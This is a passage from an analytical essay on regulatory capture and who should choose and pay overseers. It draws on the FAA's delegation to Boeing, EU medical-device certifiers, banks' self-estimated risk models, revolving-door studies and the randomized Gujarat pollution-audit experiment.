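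The FAA also mishandled the information it did have, since its test pilots knew about a change that its certification engineers didn't. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old models and communication gaps had made the process less effective. The agency had ignored its own engineers before. According to the Senate staff report, one warned that the lithium-ion battery on Boeing's 787 needed a fireproof enclosure, but the FAA required a steel box only after the batteries had caught fire.

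Delegation made these weaknesses more dangerous. The FAA office overseeing Boeing's unit had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, for about 1,500 unit members. With so few staff, the agency needed unit members who would tell it what Boeing's managers had left out. The inspector general found that unit members were not adequately independent, and cited cases in which managers had pressed them to approve work "without sufficient time to perform a review". In August 2020, the FAA (2020) had proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing, partly for alleged pressure on unit members in South Carolina.

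A manufacturer can also influence work that the agency keeps for itself. According to an investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was testing Boeing's repairs to the MAX.

The House staff report attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The history of the delegation program is better evidence for this than Boeing's concealment, because a company that controlled its regulator would have little need to mislead it. In 2012 the FAA formed an industry advisory group that promoted more delegation, and in 2015 the agency and industry adopted plans and metrics that prioritized efficiency through delegation, according to the Senate staff report. This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the industry sought the shift and took part in it. But an agency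 short of engineers might have delegated more work anyway.

### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, requires the FAA to approve each unit member and assign safety advisers who work with them directly. The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The act also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. It gives the FAA more control over who represents it, but Boeing still pays these representatives.

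The FAA was slow to carry out the reforms. It missed a September 2021 deadline to review whether it had enough technical staff. By June 2026, it had still not completed two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021, including the one about new technology in old models.

The act also required an outside review of Boeing's unit. In February 2024, the FAA Expert Panel reported that unit members questioned whether Boeing's system for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation. But the panel credited Boeing with a reorganization of the unit's management that left fewer opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its response to the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

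The FAA says it now does more of the critical design work itself. In August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it certified the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas where its review of MCAS had failed.

### Who approves each finished plane?

The type certificate covers a design, but each plane also needs its own airworthiness certificate before Boeing can deliver it. FAA managers told the inspector general that unit members are most likely to face pressure during the final inspection for this second certificate. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates after the MAX crashes and has since restored that authority.

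| Date | Boeing's authority |
|---|---|
| November 26, 2019 | The FAA stops Boeing from issuing certificates for the 737 MAX |
| February 15, 2022 | The FAA does the same for the 787, because of production problems |
| June 1, 2025 | A three-year renewal of Boeing's ODA, which the FAA granted in May, takes effect |
| September 29, 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates for some of these planes in alternate weeks |
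| July 20, 2026 | Boeing may again issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes |

FAA officials had tried to return this authority much earlier, in August 2023. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's planes had steadily improved. But according to DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the average number of problems per FAA inspection of the 737 had risen by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or nearly three in total. More thorough inspectors might explain some of the increase, but the increase can't support a claim that quality had improved. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787.

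The FAA could not produce any criteria for deciding when to return the authority. The managers behind the request didn't know about open investigations into pressure on unit members. Of the 34 allegations the inspector general reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days.

On January 5, 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when Boeing delivered the plane in October 2023. At that time only FAA employees could issue a MAX's airworthiness certificate, so the plane had entered service despite a federal inspection. Inspecting a plane at the end of the production line can't make up for poor tracking of repairs in the factory.

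The FAA's takeover of the final inspections had one clear advantage, because the FAA made Boeing schedule them in advance. Boeing had been able to present a plane to its own unit at any time, which could leave unit members too little time to inspect it before delivery. A company's unit could follow the same scheduling rule, so this protection doesn't depend on who employs the inspector.

The FAA (2025) said that the alternating weeks would free its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. The arrangement also let the agency compare Boeing's inspections with its own. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality and returned full authority to Boeing. This is better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, because the planes came from the same factories whoever inspected them. But the agency published no figures with its announcement, and Boeing's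 inspectors presumably knew that it was watching, so their results can't show how they will behave once the comparison has ended and Boeing is late with its deliveries.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, after the member had decided that the plane didn't comply. Boeing paid in January 2026, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal called such fines an easily absorbed cost of business. The FAA said it had imposed the maximum the law allowed.

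The inspector general has opened another review of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade article *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

### Europe's competing certifiers

Boeing employs its certifiers but can't seek American approval for its planes from anyone other than the FAA. By contrast, to sell all but the lowest-risk medical devices in the European Union, a manufacturer hires a notified body, an independent organization, often a private company, that a national government has authorized to certify products. The manufacturer pays the notified body and can choose one in any member state, much as a bond issuer can choose its rating agency.

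The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system starting in 1997. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

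The PIP case is weak evidence that the manufacturer's fee made its certifier lenient, though it is often used to argue against manufacturers paying their certifiers. A taxpayer-funded auditor who announced every visit could have missed the same fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old rules gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, but did require them to act on signs that a device might not comply. A Paris appeals court nevertheless held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland, PIP's certifier, had been negligent.

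Competition could still discourage thorough inspection, even if every certifier was honest, because a certifier that insisted on surprise visits would risk losing clients to rivals that did not. One remedy is to require all certifiers to make these visits. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. A 2017 regulation, which took effect for most purposes in May 2021, made them compulsory at least once every five years.

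Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, but the 2017 regulation also makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications that another body refused. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Experts from other countries help assess the notified bodies.

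Stricter standards also reduced the number of certifiers. There were about 80 in 2012, and about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect. A manufacturer that waits months for an appointment with one certifier can't as easily threaten to switch to another, but patients may wait longer for new devices, and older ones may disappear from the market. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because the notified bodies couldn't assess all the devices in time.

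## How do borrowed staff, expertise and data shape an overseer's judgment?

Boeing's engineers knew far more about MCAS than the FAA did, and the FAA would have needed their knowledge even if taxpayers had paid every certifier. Most overseers, whoever funds them, likewise depend on industry for information, expertise and staff.

### When banks estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators require a minimum amount, and banks often prefer to hold less so they can make more loans with the same capital.

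A bank's minimum capital follows the Basel agreements, a series of international standards. The basic calculation multiplies the loan by a risk weight, then by 8 percent. Under the standard approach, an unsecured €10 million loan to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100 percent, so it requires €800,000 of capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, also lets a bank use its own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula turns that estimate into the risk weight. Supervisors must approve the models, but the bank builds them from its own records.

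The table applies the Basel II formula to a €10 million loan with two and a half years to run, assuming that the bank would lose 45 percent of the loan in a default.

| Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 61% | €489,000 |
| 0.285% (a quarter lower) | 53% | €424,000 |
| 2% | 115% | €919,000 |
| 1.5% (a quarter lower) | 106% | €845,000 |

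The bank saves €65,000 of capital by lowering the estimate for the safer borrower by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it must lower the estimate for the riskier one by half a point to save €74,000. Small changes for safe borrowers are also hard to catch. Among 1,000 such companies, the higher estimate implies about four defaults a year and the lower one about three, so a supervisor could wait years to learn which was right.

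Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether German banks took advantage of this. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the new approach, and they moved their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved each model. A company that borrowed from two of these banks could therefore have one loan whose default estimate determined the bank's capital requirement and another whose estimate did not yet do so. Estimates of the same company's chance of default were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined capital, which reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

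The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. From 2008 to 2012, they averaged 1.8 percent for loans under the new approach, while between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of those loans defaulted each year. If the banks had used the actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76 percent. The banks charged about 8.8 percent interest on these loans and about 7.9 percent on their others, so they seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they had reported.

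This doesn't mean that the banks committed fraud, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse them of it. Estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when their loans moved to the new approach. The problem was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. One explanation is that a loan officer who has doubts about a borrower has less reason to record them if doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. The model then works as designed, but on incomplete information. Poor modelling is harder to blame because supervisors generally approved the most reliable models first, which should have made the estimates more accurate.

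American data show the same incentive. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates of 15 very large banks that held shares in the same loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities. The difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33 percent.

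Greater optimism among banks with little capital doesn't seem to fully explain the pattern, because it remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself as its capital changed. The pattern was strongest for loans to private companies, which outsiders know least about. The weaker banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates they charged, which would be surprising if the banks believed their own figures.

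Neither study compares supervisors with different sources of funding, so neither shows whether fees make the problem worse. They do show that the problem can arise even when supervisors are not lenient, because the figures are already biased when supervisors receive them.

Regulators can spot outliers by collecting several banks' estimates for the same loan, although Plosser and Santos warn that banks might respond by reporting whatever they expect the others to report. They also suggest that the penalty for a biased estimate should cost a bank more than an honest estimate would. Regulators could also rely less on the banks' figures. Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules, and the later Basel III agreement keeps the models but limits how far they can reduce required capital. But Basel I's simple rules, which required the same capital for every loan in a broad category, gave banks a reason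 to choose the riskiest and most profitable loans in it.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an overseer and the firms it oversees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019) quotes Barney Frank, a former congressman, who thought it contrary to human nature for a rating analyst to criticize a firm and then hope to work there. But a firm may also hire officials for their skill, which gives them a reason to show it by being thorough or even tough. Both theories predict that many officials will leave for industry, so researchers can't decide between them by counting departures and have to look at what officials did before they left.

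The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners. Examiners who later left for one of these firms had granted it 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents. Those patents received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests they were weaker.

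The patent office assigns applications almost at random among the examiners in each technical unit, so these examiners had not just picked the easy ones. To test whether examiners had favored and later joined firms simply because they had always admired the firms' work, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the fact that examiners often take jobs near the university they attended. Examiners who eventually left had been more generous to firms near their old university, which they had chosen before they examined any patents. Those who stayed showed no such pattern. Leniency was also greatest in years when firms were hiring.

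The results could arise without any explicit deal. An examiner can't know which firm will have a vacancy, and so has reason to avoid annoying any likely employer. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the examiner's eventual employer.

Credit rating analysts also favour their future employers, but the effect is smaller. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at about 10 percent of a standard deviation in ratings.

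Elisabeth Kempf's study of analysts at Moody's found that those who left to work for firms whose securities they had rated gave those firms no different ratings on average. According to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors*, their performance on those firms' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's. Kempf also found that these analysts were more accurate overall than their colleagues. A ban on such moves might therefore prevent some biased ratings in an analyst's final months but deprive the agency of several years of better ones.

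### Why securities lawyers get tougher

SEC lawyers show nearly the opposite pattern. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had won tougher outcomes than their colleagues. The earlier cases of lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of this specialization had brought 28 percent more in damages than those of lawyers who joined a firm at the median. They were also 6.8 percent more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to name the chief executive.

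Better lawyers may win more cases and get better jobs. If so, the prospect of a job did not make anyone try harder. deHaan and colleagues answer that good lawyers also leave for other firms, but only those who joined specialist firms had tougher enforcement outcomes. They also found some signs of leniency on some measures among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

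The SEC doesn't publish the names of people it investigated but never charged, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. For a lawyer who wanted to please a future employer, the safest way would be to drop a case early, and the study wouldn't include that case. In The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the findings but doubted that a single study could track every effect of the revolving door.

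The careers of bank regulators also fit poorly with the theory that industry rewards leniency with jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 35,000 career histories that current and former regulators had posted online. More regulators left for industry when enforcement was severe, including when states were compared within the same year, whereas the theory predicts that fewer would leave. But these are totals, so banks could still have rewarded many individual regulators for leniency.

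Lucca and colleagues think their results fit a different incentive, which they call regulatory schooling. Banks pay for people who understand the rules, so regulators gain if the rules are complicated. The harm to the public would then be needlessly complex rules, not lax enforcement. They didn't measure complexity, so this remains a conjecture.

The difference between patent examiners and SEC lawyers probably comes from what each can offer a future employer. A junior examiner decides an application from a firm they might join, and supervisors often approve the decision without much checking, so a favorable decision benefits the firm immediately. An SEC lawyer usually brings a case against a company but hopes to work for a law firm that defends such companies. The law firm wants someone who knows how to fight these cases, and tough enforcement brings it more clients. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The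 Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly concludes that the revolving door's merits vary by agency.

Much less of the evidence here is about people who move from industry to an overseer. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers, but the sample was smaller.

### Supervisors who work inside the bank

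Supervisors can adopt a firm's outlook even if they never want to work there. American regulators station teams of supervisors inside the largest banks, and these supervisors may meet the same managers every day for years.

After the 2008 crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. He reported in 2009 that some people believed supervisors had deferred too much to banks and so had been less forceful in finding and pursuing problems. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the quotation, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

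Insiders' testimony is valuable because supervisors' deference to banks leaves few records. But Beim's witnesses spoke after the crisis had shown which warnings mattered, and he had no comparison group of supervisors who worked outside the banks. His report also described an internal culture too risk-averse to respond quickly, and supervisors who are afraid to speak up may defer to a bank whether or not they work inside it.

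Officials can also become biased when they have contact with only one side. SEC lawyers deal with defence lawyers throughout an investigation but rarely meet the lawyers who represent shareholders suing the same company. ProMarket argues that SEC lawyers may absorb the defence lawyers' hostility to shareholder lawsuits through this contact, even if nobody offers them a job.

The usual remedy is to rotate staff. The OCC and the Federal Reserve have policies of rotating supervisors of large banks every five years. In 2024 the GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had no such rule for the case managers of its large banks, as American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports. The FDIC rotated the examiners in charge of inspections, but a case manager could stay with one bank for years.

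The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at reactors and has traditionally limited each to about seven years at one plant. Comparing the problems that inspectors report early and late in their postings could help test whether that limit is short enough. A decline could be a sign of capture, but it could also mean that a good inspector got the plant to fix its problems. Capture would be more likely if the next inspector immediately found many more problems.

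Frequent rotation can reduce personal loyalty but make the overseer more dependent on the firm for information. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks that use their own models have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters, and a newly arrived supervisor must learn how they work from the bank's own staff. Replacing a team's members one at a time would limit the loss of knowledge.

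Supervisors could also work elsewhere and visit the bank when necessary. The OCC planned to move its teams out of large banks' offices, but its head dropped the plan in 2017, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. An easier safeguard is to record disagreements. The OCC's procedures require staff to document those between examiners and their supervisors, and the GAO found that the agency generally follows its procedures for turning concerns into enforcement. A written record makes it harder for a manager to suppress an examiner's objection, but it won't help if the whole team shares the bank's view.

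### Borrowed staff and outside experts

A secondment can combine all of these problems, because a firm's employee works temporarily for its overseer while expecting to return to the firm. In 2013 the Public Accounts Committee of the British House of Commons criticized the four largest accounting firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help develop tax law. The committee was concerned that these staff then returned to their firms and advised clients on avoiding tax under the same law.

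Cases like this are weaker evidence than the studies of careers. They show that a seconded employee had the opportunity to help their firm, and perhaps that the firm profited, but not that secondment changed the rules. Testing that would require comparing what an overseer did on similar questions with and without borrowed staff. Even that comparison could mislead, because agencies tend to borrow staff for the questions they understand least.

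The FDA's advisory committees are panels of outside experts who vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Many of these experts are specialists whom drug companies have paid for research or consulting. The agency does not have to follow the committees' votes, and it approved aducanumab after a committee voted against the drug.

In a 2006 article in the medical journal JAMA, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made votes less favourable to drugs but would not have reversed the outcome of any meeting. In a 2014 study of votes from 1997 to 2011, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its drug. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such bias.

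The second result suggests that dependence on one company matters more than industry money in general. But companies may choose consultants who already think well of their drugs, in which case the payments would not have changed any votes. Counting votes also misses the influence a member has by persuading others during the discussion.

### What an overseer loses by refusing

An overseer that refused to hire from industry, or barred its staff from moving there, would find it harder to recruit. When Tabakovic and Wollmann revised their study in 2024, a patent examiner with about two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly hired patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Some people take the lower salary because it leads to the higher one. If the patent office closed off that route, it would have to pay more or accept weaker candidates. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore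 caution against reading their results as a case for "cooling-off" periods, which make officials wait before joining a firm they oversaw. The prospect of a better job may also make examiners work harder, an effect their study couldn't measure.

Banking regulators already struggle to keep their staff. According to Lucca and colleagues, about 88 percent of staff who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64 percent of those who started two decades later did. The best-educated staff left soonest. A strict ban on industry ties could make the problem worse, and an overseer without enough skilled people must accept more of what the firm tells it.

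Narrower rules can reduce the conflict of interest while keeping the expertise. They can require officials who apply for a job at a firm to stop working on its files, and have someone else review their recent decisions about the firm after they leave. Rating agencies in the United States already have to review the work of analysts who join an issuer. At the patent office, such a review would catch favours to the firm that hired the examiner, but would miss favours to neighbouring firms that might have hired them.

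## What changes when inspectors are no longer chosen and paid by those they inspect?

In 2009 the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat let economists change how factories got their pollution auditors. The economists chose at random which factories would use the new system, so later differences between the two groups are unlikely to reflect differences that already existed between the factories. Researchers studying rating agencies and company auditors have not had this advantage.

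### Buying a clean report

Since 1996, a court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

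These safeguards did little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to plants and auditors, a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At such low prices, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported. According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, industry representatives were also asking the court to reconsider the scheme, and the board agreed to test a replacement.

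The experiment covered 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them entered the new system for 2009 and 2010, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an audit firm at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
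3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these rechecks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

### False reports fell by about 80 percent

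Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the limit for particulates in smoke, but the rechecks found only 41 percent within it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks, as might be expected if auditors were inventing readings that would pass without standing out.

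Under the old system, auditors reported that about 85 percent of readings across all pollutants were within the limits, while 56 percent of the rechecked readings were within them. The new system cut this gap of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80 percent.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The same firms therefore reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

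### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research centre, gives the reduction as 28 percent. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

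A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also raise the estimate. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

The board's penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 percent of the time. Better audits therefore gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to clean up.

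The team's report to 3ie, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes a parallel trial of more frequent government inspections. Recently retired board staff raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year. Citations more than doubled, but costly penalties barely increased and pollution did not fall significantly. The analysis was preliminary, and the estimated effect on pollution was about half that of the audit reform, so more inspections may have helped a little.

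### Why the experiment can't credit payment alone

In the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to plants, no longer paid by them, given a higher fee, subject to rechecks and eventually offered bonuses for accuracy. The sample was too small to test these changes separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. An auditor whose work was never rechecked could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and auditors could still get work by being known as lenient if they weren't randomly assigned.

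In an earlier draft, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) used a simple model to explain how the changes interact. Let *V* be the future business an auditor would lose if the regulator caught a false report, *q* the chance of being caught, and *D* the extra future business that a reputation for leniency brings. A plant that hires its own auditor must pay at least *qV* − *D* more for a false report than for an honest one. If the regulator almost never checks, this amount is negative, so auditors will charge less for a false report.

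Suppose *V* is 100,000 rupees, *D* is 20,000, and the fine for excess pollution is 30,000. A plant that can't clean up cheaply will buy a false report unless the premium exceeds the fine, which happens only when *q* is above 50 percent. If the plant can't choose its auditor or vary the fee, only the auditor's own incentives matter. The auditor will report honestly if *qV* is at least *D*, which is true when *q* is at least 20 percent. Random assignment with a fixed fee thus lets a regulator get honest reports with much less checking, but this advantage disappears if the plant can secretly bribe its assigned auditor.

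In this model, the fee can come from anyone as long as it can't depend on the report. A fixed fee from the plant would meet that condition as well as payment from a central pool would.

The board's later reform is close to this arrangement. Since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed cost for the audit. Rechecking a sample of these audits would help show whether auditors still report honestly when the plant pays for the audit but doesn't choose the auditor. Anyone designing a pooled fund, including one for AI assessments, would have to decide who picks the assessor separately from how the assessor is paid.

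The original experiment gives weaker evidence about the other changes. Reported pollution in the new system was falling during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up, and then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. Reports from the old system showed no such jump. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a recent recheck at one of their clients, which suggests that rechecks helped too. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing of the bonuses, and they call the evidence on rechecks tentative.

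No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with each change tested separately. A later trial in Surat tested a market in pollution permits. According to Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?*, its results appeared in an economics journal in May 2025. Factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others, J-PAL reports. Factories in both groups had devices that sent live readings to the regulator, so the result concerns the permit market and is little help in deciding who should choose or pay an auditor.

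### Drivers who can go to another garage

Vehicle emissions tests come closer to isolating the effect of letting customers choose their inspector. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, and often has several licensed garages to choose from. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The economist Thomas Hubbard had earlier found that California drivers tended to return to garages that had passed their cars.

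Customers pay for the test whether or not the garage has rivals nearby. When there are more rivals, customers can go elsewhere more easily, so a garage risks losing more business by failing a car. Bennett and colleagues argue that this pressure is worse when rules restrict price competition, since garages then have fewer legal ways to attract customers.

The researchers didn't assign competitors at random, and garages with many competitors nearby may test newer or better-maintained cars. That could explain their higher pass rates, but it doesn't easily explain why they lose a larger share of the customers whose cars they fail.

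Inspectors still have discretion when a machine does the testing. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, examined what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change, and owners could hardly have repaired so many cars so quickly. The number of readings also dropped sharply at the limit, much as the invented readings in Gujarat clustered just below the limit there.

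### Who pays the factory auditor?

Many companies require their overseas suppliers to follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. Auditors visit the factories to check compliance, and either the buyer or the supplier pays them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers to study what affects the number of violations auditors report.

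Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. This finding is among the most direct field evidence on payment, along with rating agencies' switch to charging bond issuers in the 1970s. But buyers may choose to pay for audits of the suppliers they trust least, and those factories probably have more violations to find. A supplier that pays may also have more say over who audits it. A study could isolate the effect of payment by randomly assigning who pays and having a third party choose the auditor.

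Audit teams also reported fewer violations at suppliers they had visited before. As with inspectors who stay at one reactor for years, the cause could be familiarity, or the suppliers may have already fixed the problems. Sending new teams to some factories and returning teams to others, again at random, would help show which.

Audit teams also reported fewer violations when they were less experienced, less trained or all male. In a separate study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when their auditors were highly trained, and most of all when the monitoring programme also signalled a cooperative approach. An independent auditor may therefore do less for workers if poorly trained. These studies can't show how much training would offset the effect of being paid by the supplier.

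### Bias without a bribe

In Gujarat, some auditors probably knew that their reports were false. An honest auditor's judgment can also shift in a client's favor, which is easier to detect in laboratory experiments because researchers can ask people what they privately believe.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared the public statements and private judgments of participants affiliated with an interested party. Their private judgments still leaned towards their own side, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If they had only been saying what their side wanted to hear, their private judgments should have been more neutral, so they seem to have believed their biased assessments.

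*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without noticing. For example, an auditor might have to decide whether a client's unpaid invoice is a bad debt. The client's finance director offers a plausible reason to expect payment, and nobody argues the other side. The auditor accepts it, and next year accepts a slightly weaker reason because it resembles the last one. Each decision is defensible, no one has offered a bribe, and the auditor sincerely believes the decisions are honest.

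Punishing dishonesty does little to reduce this bias, because the auditor doesn't feel dishonest. Disclosure may not help either. According to Management And Accounting Web's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, investors can't accurately adjust for a conflict of interest they read about, and disclosing it could even make auditors more biased.

These experiments show that affiliation can bias private judgment, but their brief laboratory tasks leave out much of an auditor's working life. Review by colleagues and concern for their reputations could reduce the bias in real auditors, while serving the same client for years could increase it.

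### Which levers did each study change?

The table compares the main studies on five things a reform can change: who pays the overseer, who chooses the overseer, whether the relationship continues, who checks the overseer's work, and whether the overseer is rewarded for accuracy.

| Study | Payment | Selection | Renewal | Checking | Reward for accuracy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
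| Gujarat audits (Duflo and colleagues) | Central pool, higher flat fee | Random assignment | Plants could not rehire or dismiss auditors | A fifth of readings | Yes, in the second year | False reports of compliance fell by about 80% |
| Gujarat inspections (Duflo and colleagues) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | More visits to plants, but no rechecks of inspectors | No | No significant fall in pollution |
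| Emissions tests (Bennett and colleagues) | Customer pays throughout | More rivals to choose from | Easier to switch | Not compared | No | More rivals, more passes |
| Factory audits (Short and colleagues) | Supplier or buyer | May vary with the payer | New or returning team | Not compared | No | Fewer reported violations when the supplier paid or the team returned |
| Laboratory judgments (Moore and colleagues) | Not isolated from affiliation | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Incentives for objectivity | Private judgments stayed biased |

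There is stronger evidence that it matters who chooses inspectors than that it matters who pays them, by itself. Only the factory audits allow a comparison of different payers without other reforms happening at the same time, and the payers weren't assigned at random.

### From measurement to judgment

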